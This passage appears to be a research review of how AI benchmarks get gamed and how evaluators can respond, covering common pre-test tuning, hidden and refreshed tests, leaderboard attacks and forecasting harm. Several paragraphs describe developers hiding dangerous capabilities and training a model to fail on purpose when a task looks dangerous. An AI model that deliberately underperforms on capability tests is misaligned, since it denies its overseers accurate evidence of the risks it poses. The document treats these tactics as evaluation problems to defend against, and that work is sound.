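Chen and colleagues study a remedy called tune-before-test, their name for the train-before-test protocol that Zhang and colleagues recommended. The designer gives every model the same amount of training for the test, Δ, before scoring it. A developer can still add its own effort e, and its model then scores v(θ, Δ + e). Because preparation has diminishing returns, the common training uses up the easiest gains, and overtaking takes at least as much extra effort as before. With enough common training, the reward for overtaking is no greater than the effort it takes at every place in the ranking. It is then an equilibrium for no developer to add effort, and the ranking in that equilibrium follows capability.

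Chen and colleagues estimated how much extra training one model needs to overtake another, using five models from the Qwen2.5 family with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. One of their tests was Winogrande, which asks what a pronoun in a sentence refers to. They trained each model for up to 3,000 steps, with eight examples per step, and fitted a curve to its scores. According to the curves, one of the models could overtake the next with 18 extra steps if there were no common training. After 3,000 common steps, it would need at least 384,668 extra steps.

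The common training used 24,000 examples per model, and a developer would need about 3.1 million more, or 384,668 steps, to change the ranking. This is strong evidence that the training needed to overtake a higher-ranked model rises steeply. The exact figure is much less certain because it comes from extending the curves to more than 100 times the amount of training that anyone measured. Even if it is right, a large developer could afford to train a small model on three million short questions, though finding that many useful ones might be harder. Whether this much extra training would deter developers depends on how much the higher rank is worth to them.

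The effect is so large partly because the stronger models also learned faster from the training. In one pair, the weaker model learned about a third as fast as the stronger one and needed about 14 steps to catch up without common training. If the higher place were worth 1,000 steps of effort, Chen and colleagues estimate that about four steps of common training would prevent overtaking. If the two models learned equally fast, the same formula would give about 73 steps. Leading developers' models may be closer to each other in learning speed than Qwen models of very different sizes.

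The Qwen models' scores on another test, HellaSwag, were so far apart that further training could not make a smaller model catch up with a larger one, so there was no race between developers to prevent. The theory also treats a developer's preparation and the designer's as interchangeable, but a developer might use practice environments that teach something the common training does not. Unless the designer chose the tuning material unpredictably, a developer might also learn what it looks like and build a model that improves unusually fast on it.

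### Rankings that agree with each other

If unequal preparation distorts rankings, giving every model the same preparation should make the rankings from different tests more similar. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 61 models, each with up to 14 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks that included tests of language, science, mathematics and medicine. They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, producing 1,464 tuned models.

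Kendall's τ measures agreement between two tests as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 without the common training to 0.76 with it. If there are no ties, two tests went from agreeing on 76 per cent of model pairs, on average, to agreeing on 88 per cent. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, including the two mathematics tests, where τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

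Zhang and colleagues examined whether heavy training might make rankings agree for some reason unrelated to the models' underlying quality. They ranked the models by how well each predicted ordinary text before any of the common training. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the later benchmark rankings, with an average τ of 0.78, so the common training seems to reveal differences that already existed. For models that developers had trained to follow instructions, the agreement was only 0.51, so this evidence is weaker for the kind of model most people use.

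Much of the agreement may also come from the wide range of model sizes. The largest model has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, so most tests would probably rank those two correctly. The leading models from rival companies differ much less. Equal preparation may still improve agreement among them, but the average across all the models tested does not show by how much.

The protocol also needs suitable training data, which many newer benchmarks do not provide. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) instead uses a single example, followed by reinforcement learning on the benchmark's remaining questions. This makes model rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, much more similar. An evaluator could therefore use some form of equal preparation even for a test without a training set.

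### Choosing weights with the response in mind

A designer can also influence developers' effort by changing how much each question counts. Haupt and colleagues assume that a laboratory dislikes risk and that its score depends partly on luck. For a test with one item, they derive the best weight as

v* = xw/(x + rs)

Here w is the value to society of better performance on the item, x is how much performance improves per unit of weight, s is the variance of the luck, and r is how risk-averse the laboratory is.

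The formula gives the weight v* that maximizes the benefit to society minus the laboratory's costs. The laboratory responds to a weight v by improving performance by xv, which is worth wxv to society. Its effort costs xv²/2, and the risk costs it rsv²/2.

Suppose w is 1, x is 2, r is 0.5 and s is 1. The best weight is then 2/2.5, or 0.8. For an item that is harder to improve, with x = 0.5, the best weight is 0.5. If the first item were noisier, with s = 3, its best weight would fall to 0.57. Real tests also differ in noise. Haupt and colleagues found that chance differences between training runs affected HellaSwag scores more than MMLU scores, even after adjusting for question difficulty.

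Most benchmarks count every question equally. Haupt and colleagues argue that this directs effort to questions on which fine-tuning can raise scores cheaply. They estimate that the median cost of a given improvement is $8,500 on questions where fine-tuning is the cheapest method and $250,000 on questions where pretraining is the cheapest. These estimates come from models with 4 billion parameters and may not hold for much larger ones.

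The formula assigns the value w to any improvement on an item, even one that comes from practice that helps only on the test. It is even harder to apply to dangerous capabilities. If better performance does harm, w is negative and so is the best weight. With w = −1 and the other numbers from the first case, the weight is −0.8, which rewards the laboratory for a lower score. The laboratory could earn that reward by removing the dangerous skill or by hiding it. Haupt and colleagues base their actual values for w on what workers want AI to do, and they acknowledge that this leaves out effects on safety.

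### From a fair ranking to a forecast of harm

A regulator who has the right ranking still needs to know how much harm to expect. The earlier forecasts, for example, put three models in the right order but predicted only half the harm that occurred. After equal preparation, an evaluator cannot use the old forecast rule to estimate the amount of harm, because it describes models scored without the common training. A new rule would need a record of scores after that training and of later harm. Zhang and colleagues do not supply this record, because they compared benchmark rankings with each other and with how well models predict text.

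The theorem also does not cover developers who want low scores. In the game, effort can only raise a score, and a better rank always brings at least as large a reward. When a high score leads to extra safeguards, a developer might prefer a lower one. Chen and colleagues' theorem therefore does not guarantee that developers would stop preparing for a dangerous-capability test.

Tuning models before testing them for hazardous knowledge could still be very useful. Łucki and colleagues found that unlearning can leave such knowledge in a model, and an evaluator who tuned every model before testing it would be more likely to find knowledge that a developer had hidden but not removed. Scores after tuning would be most relevant to models that people can download and train themselves.

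An evaluator can fine-tune a downloadable model independently, but needs the developer's help to fine-tune a closed one. Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial developers do not make fine-tuning easy. They argue that the protocol would give developers a reason to allow it, which seems plausible when a good result attracts customers. It is less plausible when fine-tuning might reveal a danger and delay a release, so a regulator would probably have to require access. For a test of weapons knowledge, the training material and the tuned model would also need protection, because good training material would be dangerous to publish and the tuned model might be more dangerous than the original.

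Assuming that each model has a single underlying quality also creates a problem for forecasts of specific dangers. The assumption has some support on ordinary tests. Zhang and colleagues found that one factor accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in scores after models were prepared equally, up from 70 per cent before. But none of their 24 benchmarks tested cyberattack or weapons knowledge. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* also found some lasting differences between developers on Arena. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either stronger in every quarter than its overall level would suggest or weaker in every quarter.

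Chen and colleagues allow for several capabilities if the benchmark combines them into one number with fixed weights. The ranking is then right for that combination, but a particular harm may depend on a different one. Suppose one model has a general ability of 8 and a virology ability of 2, while another has 6 for both. A benchmark that gives general ability 90 per cent of the weight and virology the rest rates them 7.4 and 6. If the danger depends 70 per cent on virology, they rate 3.8 and 6 for danger, so the model that came second is more dangerous. A developer could create such a difference by filtering virology out of the training data. Further training on the general benchmark would not correct the order, because the ranking is already right for what that benchmark measures.

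## Secret, randomised and refreshed tests

Equal preparation makes a ranking fairer for the skills a benchmark covers, but it gives developers no reason to work on anything else. An evaluator can also try to keep developers from knowing what the test covers by hiding the questions, drawing them at random or replacing them regularly. If this made scores twice as hard to move in the worked model, the variation in effort k would fall from 4 to 1, and the stable rule's squared error from 0.50 to 0.32.

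### Rewarding skills the evaluator cannot test

Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, study a game between an evaluator and a developer. Society needs models that do well on a large set of tasks, some of which matter more than others, but the evaluator knows only some of these tasks. The developer often has private tests and may know more of the tasks. The evaluator first announces how the test will work. The developer then builds the model it expects to score highest, and finally the evaluator chooses the tasks and scores the model.

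Suppose four kinds of security flaw matter equally, but the evaluator has programs with only two of them. If the evaluator publishes those programs, Alder gains nothing from training on the other two kinds. Truong and colleagues prove that if a fixed, published set of tasks leaves anything out, there is some possible set of needs for which the highest-scoring model is not the best one for society. Their proof adds a missing task that matters a great deal and favours a different model. A published test may still work well in practice if training for it also improves the missing skills.

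Now suppose the evaluator hides the programs and scores each model on one of them, drawn at random. Alder doesn't know which kinds of flaw the programs contain. If it thinks all four are equally likely, it does best to train equally on all four, even though two can never come up. The method works here because Alder overestimates what the evaluator knows.

It works less well if the developer's beliefs are different. Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society, compared with the best possible model, is at most

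4B × TV

B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on the same task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between how much each task matters and how likely the developer thinks it is. If Alder gives the four kinds of flaw probabilities of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, TV is 0.10 and the loss is at most 0.4B. If Alder correctly guesses that only the first two kinds can come up, TV is 0.50 and the limit is 2B, which is useless because the loss can never be more than B. Alder will then train only for those two kinds, as it would for a published test.

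The method therefore works best when developers know more than the evaluator but believe that the evaluator knows as much as they do. It cannot encourage developers to work on skills they have never thought of.

### What developers learn from each round

A score from one random task is very noisy, since a model that solves half of all tasks will score either 0 or 100 per cent. If the evaluator draws n tasks, the variance of the average score falls to about σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the model's scores on individual tasks. But Truong and colleagues assume that developers see the tasks after each round, so a larger draw also tells them more about the evaluator's tasks.

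In this part of their model, the developer starts with beliefs that match society's needs and gives them as much weight as one observation of every task. After the developer has seen m of the evaluator's tasks, a share m/(m + |F|) of its belief comes from them, where |F| is the number of tasks that matter. The loss is then at most

4Bm/(m + |F|)

With 400 tasks and ten rounds, showing the developer eight tasks a round makes m 80. A sixth of the developer's belief then comes from the tasks it has seen, and the limit is 0.67B. Showing one task a round gives a limit of only 0.10B. These are worst cases, and the formula stops being informative once the limit passes B. This happens when the developer has seen 134 tasks, which takes 17 rounds at eight tasks a round.

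### Correcting what the test covers

Even with one task a round, developers will eventually learn which skills the evaluator can test. Truong and colleagues therefore want the evaluator to keep changing the test's coverage. In their model, the evaluator finds one gap each round, with larger gaps more likely to be found, and moves a share ρ of the test's weight to tasks near that gap. If ρ is 0.1, the original selection of tasks keeps only 35 per cent of its weight after ten rounds. User complaints, reports of failures in use and regular coverage audits could all reveal gaps.

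What developers have learned then goes out of date after about 1/ρ rounds, so they never have more than about n/ρ useful observations. Truong and colleagues add the variance of the score to a simplified measure of how far these observations can misdirect training:

σ²/n + n/(ρ|F| + n)

The sum is smallest when

n = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ)

For ρ = 0.1, 400 tasks and σ = 0.5, this gives 3.4, and the best whole number is three.

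| Tasks shown per round | Variance of the score | Misdirected training | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

If the evaluator corrects the test twice as fast, the best number rises to five.

A score from three tasks has a standard error of about 29 percentage points, which is too imprecise for forecasting harm. The formula gives a unit of variance the same weight as a unit of misdirected training, but a forecaster who has to apply a safety threshold would usually care more about precision and use more tasks.

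### A simulation based on MMLU-Pro

Truong and colleagues tested their theory with a simulation built from 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They used the pattern of right and wrong answers to identify eight underlying skills, then ran the game with 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew about only four of the skills, so it had only 90 tasks to test with. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills.

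The developer neglected the other four skills however many tasks the evaluator published. When the evaluator instead used one random hidden task, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best result for society. Developers that knew about fewer skills did worse.

In a version with 200 rounds and no correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator showed more tasks. With ρ at 0.1 or 0.2, the loss rose at first and then fell. Total loss over all rounds ranged from less than 0.1 to more than 7, depending on the number of tasks shown and the rate of correction. It was highest when the evaluator showed many tasks and corrected slowly, and Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks operate this way by default.

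The formula for the number of tasks was a rough guide at best. For ρ = 0.01 it gave about ten tasks a round, but three worked best in the simulation. For ρ = 0.1 it gave about 12, but 34 worked best, although a wide range of numbers did almost as well. Both comparisons set σ to about 1.4, while scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5.

The simulation also assumes that developers respond as they do in the theory, so it shows that the theory's main conclusions hold for a realistic set of tasks, but not that real companies would train more broadly for a hidden test. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that developers' beliefs are hard to measure and that evaluators may struggle to add tasks quickly. HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks, added about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

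### Tests that developers want to fail

Truong and colleagues recommend hidden random tests for high-stakes areas such as AI safety, where many dangers are still unknown. They assume that a higher score is always better for both the developer and society. This assumption fits a test of how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, but their proofs do not cover dangerous-capability tests, where a developer may want a low score.

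Some of this reasoning applies here too. If Birch doesn't know which dangerous topics could come up, removing its model's knowledge of just a few is unlikely to lower the score much. Birch would have to remove dangerous knowledge much more widely, which would also reduce the harm the model could do. However, Birch could instead train the model to fail on purpose whenever a task looks dangerous. Choosing tasks at random doesn't prevent this, because the same habit lowers the score whichever tasks are chosen.

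A hidden test would give a developer like Alder, which wants a high score, a reason to build real skill at exploiting all four kinds of flaw. The score would then predict the number of break-ins better, but there would also be more break-ins. An evaluator trying to reduce harm might therefore not want to encourage that skill.

### What scores reveal by themselves

An evaluator can get precise scores without revealing any tasks by testing each model on the whole hidden set and publishing only the total score. But developers who can submit models often enough can still learn about the hidden answers from these totals.

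Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on the kind of leaderboard that Kaggle uses for its contests. Suppose the hidden test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions. An attacker submits 1,000 sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50 per cent, and then answers each question as most of the kept sets did. Each kept set is slightly better than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The final answers should get about 61 per cent right, although the attacker has not read any of the questions, while the same method would get 50 per cent on new questions.

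Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Suppose Breach-100 used a margin of five points and rounded published scores to the nearest five. A developer whose successive models scored 50, 52, 49, 56 and 58 would see 50, 50, 50, 55 and 55. With that margin, a developer can see at most about 20 improvements, and so has few chances to learn from the scores. In the random-answer attack, each improvement also makes the next one less likely.

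The possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions on an ordinary leaderboard, but more slowly than the logarithm of that number with the Ladder. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The ranking hardly changed, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Honest competitors would therefore have lost little, although the original leaderboard had shown little sign of overfitting in that contest.

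Participants can weaken this protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer that privately enters 27 versions of a model would gain a similar advantage if the site treated each version as a separate participant.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) address the same problem for researchers who repeatedly check their results against one hidden dataset. In one experiment, they generated 10,000 random variables and unrelated labels. A simulated researcher chose the 500 variables that best matched the labels in both the training data and the hidden data, then used the same hidden data to measure accuracy. The measured accuracy was over 63 per cent, although no method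 could do better than 50 per cent on new data.

With a reusable holdout, the evaluator compares each result on the open data with the result on the hidden data. If the two are close, the evaluator confirms the open result and reveals nothing more. If they are far apart, the evaluator reports the hidden result with random noise added. After reporting a set number of large gaps, the evaluator stops answering. Suppose a model scores 70 on the open practice programs and the evaluator allows a gap of about four points. If the hidden score is 68, the evaluator confirms 70. If it is 58, the evaluator might report 59 and count this towards the limit.

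With this method, the simulated researcher no longer got inflated results from random data. In a second experiment, where 20 of the variables were related to the labels, the researcher could still find a good way to predict the labels.

Dwork and colleagues also describe a version that answers only yes-or-no questions about the hidden data, such as whether a score is above a threshold. This might suit a regulator who only has to decide whether a model needs safeguards, but it would give a forecaster much less information than a score.

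These methods stop developers from learning the answers to particular hidden questions, but Alder can still practise on similar programs. On a dangerous-capability test, the Ladder would also have to work in reverse and ignore small decreases. Otherwise, Birch could submit many versions of a model that differ only by luck and report the lowest score. An official evaluator who tests only a few versions a year reveals little through scores anyway.

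### Adding the questions that models get wrong

Some benchmark makers keep a test difficult by asking people to find questions that the latest model gets wrong. They add these questions to the data, developers train new models on it, and the process repeats. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) examines how far this process can improve models.

If training fitted every example perfectly, each new model would avoid all the mistakes found in earlier ones. No two models would fail on the same question, so a majority vote of three would always be right. Real training leaves some error, ε. Shirali and colleagues prove that if the initial data are similar enough to the tasks of interest, the majority vote after three rounds has an error of at most about ε², ignoring constant factors. If ε is 5 per cent, ε² is 0.25 per cent.

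More rounds may not help, because later models can get wrong what earlier ones got right. Shirali and colleagues constructed cases in which the error never falls below ε²/8. They also simulated the process on CIFAR-10 (small images) and SNLI (sentence pairs). Both times, the error stopped falling before it reached zero, although they had chosen the data so that a perfect solution existed. A more complicated design, with nine rounds in three linked groups, can reduce the error to about ε³.

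Wrong answer keys account for a larger share of a model's apparent failures as the model improves. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and a model answers 95 per cent of the other 980 correctly. It fails 49 of those and appears to fail all 20 with wrong keys, so 29 per cent of its apparent failures are errors in the test. If the model answers 99 per cent of the sound questions correctly, that share rises to about two thirds. Shirali and colleagues prove that randomly labelled examples can similarly come to make up a large part of a dynamic benchmark if they are more common than the model's own errors.

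These results are about producing better models rather than forecasting. Earlier models' failures are not a representative sample of real tasks, so a forecaster would also need ordinary questions to estimate how often a model succeeds in use.

Replacing questions on a regular schedule is simpler. According to Truong and colleagues, LiveBench updates its tasks monthly with material from recent sources. Like a twin, regular replacement guards against memorised questions but not against practice on the same types of task. Truong and colleagues' correction process would also add types of task that the test had missed.

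### Who can see the questions

Official evaluators and benchmark makers already keep some tests private. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and WMDP withholds some of its biology questions. However, a test hidden from the public may still be available to the developer whose models it measures.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, became the best-known case of an AI developer having access to a private test. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and did not reveal it when announcing the benchmark in November 2024. It disclosed that OpenAI had funded the work around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to all the questions and solutions except the solutions to a planned set of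 50.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most of them had expected only Epoch AI to use their work, and that OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions before announcing o3's results. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material. Another participant urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing. OpenAI staff said the company had not used the problems to guide o3's development.

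Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word that it had not trained o3 on FrontierMath, because the 50 problems with private solutions were not yet ready. None of this shows that the company did train on it. Even a complete set of 50 would have been a weak check. If a model solved 50 per cent of the other 250 problems and 40 per cent of these 50, the ten-point gap would be only about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. OpenAI would also have the 50 questions, so it could try to work out the answers itself.

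Comparing OpenAI's results with Epoch AI's also did not show whether training on the problems had affected the score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that OpenAI had used a set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. OpenAI may also have given its models more computing power or better tools. Any of these differences could change the score.

Testing can also expose questions to a developer, because testing a model on the developer's servers requires sending the questions there. To protect its problems, Epoch AI tested one DeepSeek model on another company's servers. Those servers proved unreliable, so Epoch AI used only 100 of the problems, which made the score less precise. Testing on another company's servers is possible only if the developer lets others run the model.

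### Whether hidden questions keep a test useful

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* compares 56 public benchmarks with four private ones. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level models have reached. By its index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, with no clear difference between public and private ones. The study concludes that benchmark makers should not rely on hidden data alone to keep a test useful.

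This is weak evidence against hiding questions. At the overall rate, about two of four private benchmarks would be saturated. If secrecy halved that rate, we would expect one, and a sample this small cannot reliably distinguish one from two. Saturation also doesn't imply test preparation, since the scores of leading models will bunch together if they have all mastered a skill, even if nobody has seen the questions. Differences between public and held-out scores are more direct evidence of preparation, though they can have other causes.

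The study finds that larger tests are less saturated, but this is partly because its index treats the same gap between models as clearer on a larger test. Older benchmarks were also somewhat more likely to be saturated, at 55 per cent of those more than five years old compared with 43 per cent of those less than two years old, though the trend was not statistically significant. The study recommends larger tests, regular updates and hidden questions that change over time.

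### Outside checks on a secret test

Fewer people can find mistakes in a secret test than in a public one, because only those with access can see the questions. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems in June 2026 and removed another 12, together 42 per cent of the test. Epoch AI does not blame secrecy for the errors, and OpenAI found many faulty tasks in public programming tests too.

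Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI discovered that its grading program had rejected correct answers to one of the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's hardest section. Each problem in that section is worth about two percentage points, so one such error could put a model on the wrong side of a safety threshold if its score was close.

Evaluators can allow some outside checks without publishing the whole test. They can release sample questions, as Epoch AI does with 12 problems, and publish old questions once they stop using them. They can also let experts inspect the current questions in confidence. For dangerous capabilities, confidential inspection seems better than full publication, which could reveal hazardous information and help developers prepare for the test. The inspectors should be independent of both the evaluator and the developers, and the evaluator should disclose who paid for the test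 and who has seen it.

A public test can avoid leaked answers if nobody knows the answers yet. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five AI systems they tested, solved two problems (3 per cent) with a budget of $300 per problem. Anyone can see the questions and check a solution. But developers can still train on similar problems, and once someone publishes a solution, later models can learn it.

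### Linking one version to the next

When an evaluator replaces questions, a score of 60 on the new version may not mean the same as 60 on the old one. A forecast rule fitted to old scores would then be wrong even if developers had not changed their behaviour. School examiners handle this by using some of the same questions in both versions, and AI evaluators can do the same.

Suppose Breach-100 and its successor share 20 programs. Older models scored an average of 50 on the first version and broke into 50 per cent of the shared programs. Newer models scored an average of 52 on the second version but broke into 60 per cent of the shared programs. The shared programs suggest that the newer models are ten points better, so they should have scored about 60 on the first version. Their actual average of 52 means that the new version is about eight points harder:

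adjustment = (old average − new average) + (gain on shared programs)

= (50 − 52) + (60 − 50) = 8

The evaluator adds eight points to each score on the new version before applying the old forecast rule. This assumes that the new version is eight points harder for models of every ability. More elaborate methods estimate the difficulty of each question and let the adjustment vary with the score.

Leaks can distort the adjustment. Suppose the two versions are equally hard and the newer models are really only two points better, but they solve 60 per cent of the shared programs because they saw some of them in training. The evaluator would still add eight points to every new score, including those of models whose developers had never seen the shared programs. Under the original forecast rule, this would raise each forecast by 0.8 break-ins a year. The evaluator can leave out shared programs that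 have suddenly become much easier than the others, but this doesn't help if all 20 have leaked.

Evaluators can give the old and new versions of a refreshed test to the same AI model without it remembering the first, which school examiners cannot do with students. They can measure the difference in difficulty by testing several models that developers finished training before the first version came out. Downloadable models are best for this, because a company can withdraw a closed model at any time. Epoch AI also reruns selected models when it changes FrontierMath's testing conditions, which helps keep scores comparable.

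Both kinds of linking assume that the two versions test the same ability. That assumption conflicts with Truong and colleagues' advice to keep adding skills that the test has missed. If the new Breach-100 includes attacks on phone networks as well as programs, adding or subtracting a fixed number of points cannot make its scores equivalent to the old ones. The evaluator could report the original skills separately and keep using the old rule for them, but would need new records of harm to forecast the effects of the added skills.

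## Checking forecasts against outcomes when people act on them

A forecast based on a completely secret test can still change the outcome it predicts, because people act on the forecast. Developers add safeguards, regulators restrict access and software companies fix flaws. The harm may then be far lower than forecast, even though the test score is still accurate.

Suppose three new models score 60, 70 and 80 on a version of Breach-100 that nobody has prepared for. The original rule forecasts 6, 7 and 8 break-ins a year, so all three models get safeguards, which prevent three quarters of the break-ins and leave 1.5, 1.75 and 2 a year. If the evaluator adds these figures to the original records for scores of 30, 40 and 50 and refits a straight line, the line slopes downwards, and the forecast for a score of 80 falls from 8 to 1.8. Under the new rule, the next model with that score would go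 without safeguards and lead to 8 break-ins a year.

Fybish and Susnjak list this among the risks of performative prediction. Refitting leads to underestimates of the risk when a forecast helps prevent the outcome it predicts, and to overestimates when it helps bring that outcome about.

OpenAI acted on this kind of forecast before it released Astra. After preliminary tests, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level. That level includes being able to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI therefore increased its testing of safeguards and security controls. If few attacks involve Astra, that won't show OpenAI overestimated the model, because these precautions may have prevented others.

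### Predicting harm and steering it

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between learning, which means fitting the data better, and steering, which means changing the data. If θ is the rule in use and θ′ is a proposed replacement, the replacement's error once it is in use is

PR(θ′) = DPR(θ, θ′) + [PR(θ′) − DPR(θ, θ′)]

The first term is the new rule's error on the current data, which a forecaster can reduce by learning. The term in brackets is the change in error caused by using the new rule, which a forecaster can reduce by steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect steering with power and discuss a measure of how far a digital platform can steer its participants through its predictions. A public evaluator has little of this power by itself, but gains a lot if a law ties safeguards to its forecasts.

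Using a forecast to steer outcomes can make the forecast more accurate but less useful. For example, suppose a model would lead to eight break-ins a year without safeguards and two with them, and a law requires safeguards when the published forecast is six or more.

| Published forecast | Break-ins that follow | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 5.9 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |

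The most accurate forecast is just below six, which leaves the public without protection. A forecast of eight has almost three times the error but prevents six break-ins a year. Judging evaluators only by accuracy would therefore reward the one whose forecast left the public unprotected.

Forecasts can also steer people towards the predicted outcome. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a plan the whole industry tried to keep up with. A published trend in AI capability could similarly encourage developers to match it, bringing forward the danger the forecast was meant to warn about.

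An evaluator can avoid the conflict between accuracy and usefulness by forecasting the harm under a stated set of safeguards:

H(m, s) = E[harm from model m | do(safeguards = s)]

The word "do" means that someone imposes the safeguards regardless of the forecast. For the model in the table, the evaluator would publish two figures, eight break-ins without safeguards and two with them. A regulator can act on these figures without making either false, and can weigh the six prevented break-ins against the cost of the safeguards.

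The description of the safeguards has to cover the other influences on deployment risk, including whether people can download the weights, because anything it leaves out can still change because of the forecast. For instance, criminals may learn from the forecast which model to use.

### When records can reveal a forecast's effect

Each model is released under one set of safeguards, so the evaluator never sees what would have happened under another. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, examine when a forecaster can work this out from past records. In their model, the outcome Y depends on the features X, such as a score, and on the forecast Ŷ. They want to know

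M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

This is the average outcome for cases with features x if someone sets the forecast to ŷ. The difficulty is that a fixed rule always gives the same forecast for the same score. Suppose the rule on Breach-100 is still to divide the score by ten, and the records show that break-ins are always 0.04 times the score. The test may simply overstate the danger, in which case the forecast has no effect. Or harm would be 0.1 times the score if nobody responded, and each unit of the forecast leads people to prevent 0.6 break-ins. Both explanations fit every record exactly, because

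0.1 × score − 0.6 × (score/10) = 0.04 × score

They imply different numbers of break-ins if the forecast were zero. For a model that scores 70, one implies 2.8 and the other implies 7.

The evaluator could test which explanation is right by choosing the published forecast at random. If a coin toss decides whether a model with a score of 70 gets a forecast of six or eight, the first explanation implies 2.8 break-ins either way, while the second implies 3.4 after the lower forecast and 2.2 after the higher one. If break-ins vary as independent random events usually do, the evaluator would need about 30 models with each forecast to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, and few benchmarks have scores for that many models.

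Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also prove that a forecaster can sometimes detect the effect of its forecasts without randomness. If forecasts come in a few categories, two models with nearly equal scores can fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and a sudden jump in harm there is probably due to the forecast. On Breach-100, a model that scores 59 leads to 5.9 break-ins, while one that scores 60 gets safeguards and leads to 1.5. The forecast may also vary with the features in a more complicated way than the outcome would by itself. If the outcome shows the same complicated pattern, the forecast is the likely cause. This inference requires some prior knowledge of how simple the direct relationship between features and outcome is.

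These methods assume that the forecast changes the outcome but not the features. That assumption fails if developers adjust their training to change a score. Comparing scores of 59 and 60 is particularly unreliable if some developers deliberately stopped at 59. The assumption is more plausible for a model that was finished when the forecast came out, since its score can no longer change.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculate the error that comes from ignoring a forecast's effect on the outcome. Suppose each unit of the forecast changes the outcome by α, and a model is fitted to outcomes under one forecasting rule. Under a new rule, the model's squared error rises by α² times the average squared difference between the two rules' forecasts. If α is 0.6 and the forecasts differ by two, the extra error is 1.44. To estimate α, the evaluator needs a record of the forecasts that people saw, as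 well as the scores and outcomes.

### Experiments an evaluator could run

An evaluator would find it hard to justify tossing a coin to decide whether to publish a forecast that is too low if that forecast left a dangerous model without safeguards. It can instead randomise choices it would have to make anyway.

An evaluator can write tests in matched pairs and toss a coin to decide which test in each pair to publish and which to withhold. Suppose models average 50 on both sets at the start, and two years later average 70 on the published tests and 62 on the withheld ones. Publication then explains eight of the 20 points gained on the published tests. The other 12 come from general progress or from preparation that helped on both sets. The coin toss prevents the evaluator from favoring easier tests when choosing which to publish. The experiment measures how publication changed scores but not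 how it changed the harm, because the same models are tested on both sets and lead to only one set of break-ins.

The evaluator could measure that by sending a detailed forecast to some industries a month before others. This is easiest to defend when the evaluator lacks the staff to brief everyone at once. But attackers may move to the industries that haven't been warned. If break-ins fall from 100 to 80 among those warned early and rise from 100 to 110 among the rest, an evaluator who simply compares the two groups would conclude that the warning prevented 30 break-ins, although the total fell by only ten.

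Registering forecasts in advance takes less work and prevents an evaluator from reinterpreting them later. The record should state the harm, the period, the safeguards and who will count the outcomes. Suppose an evaluator gives an 80 per cent chance that a model will lead to fewer than three break-ins with its filters on. If there are fewer than three, the squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Otherwise, it is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. If the developer releases the model without filters, this forecast is void and a separate forecast for an unfiltered release counts instead.

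Voiding forecasts makes the scores harder to interpret. Regulators will usually require safeguards for the models that look most dangerous, so the evaluator's forecasts for release without safeguards can be checked mainly on the safer models. Good scores on the safer models do not show how well the evaluator would forecast the harm from a dangerous model released without safeguards.

### Simulated attacks in 2026

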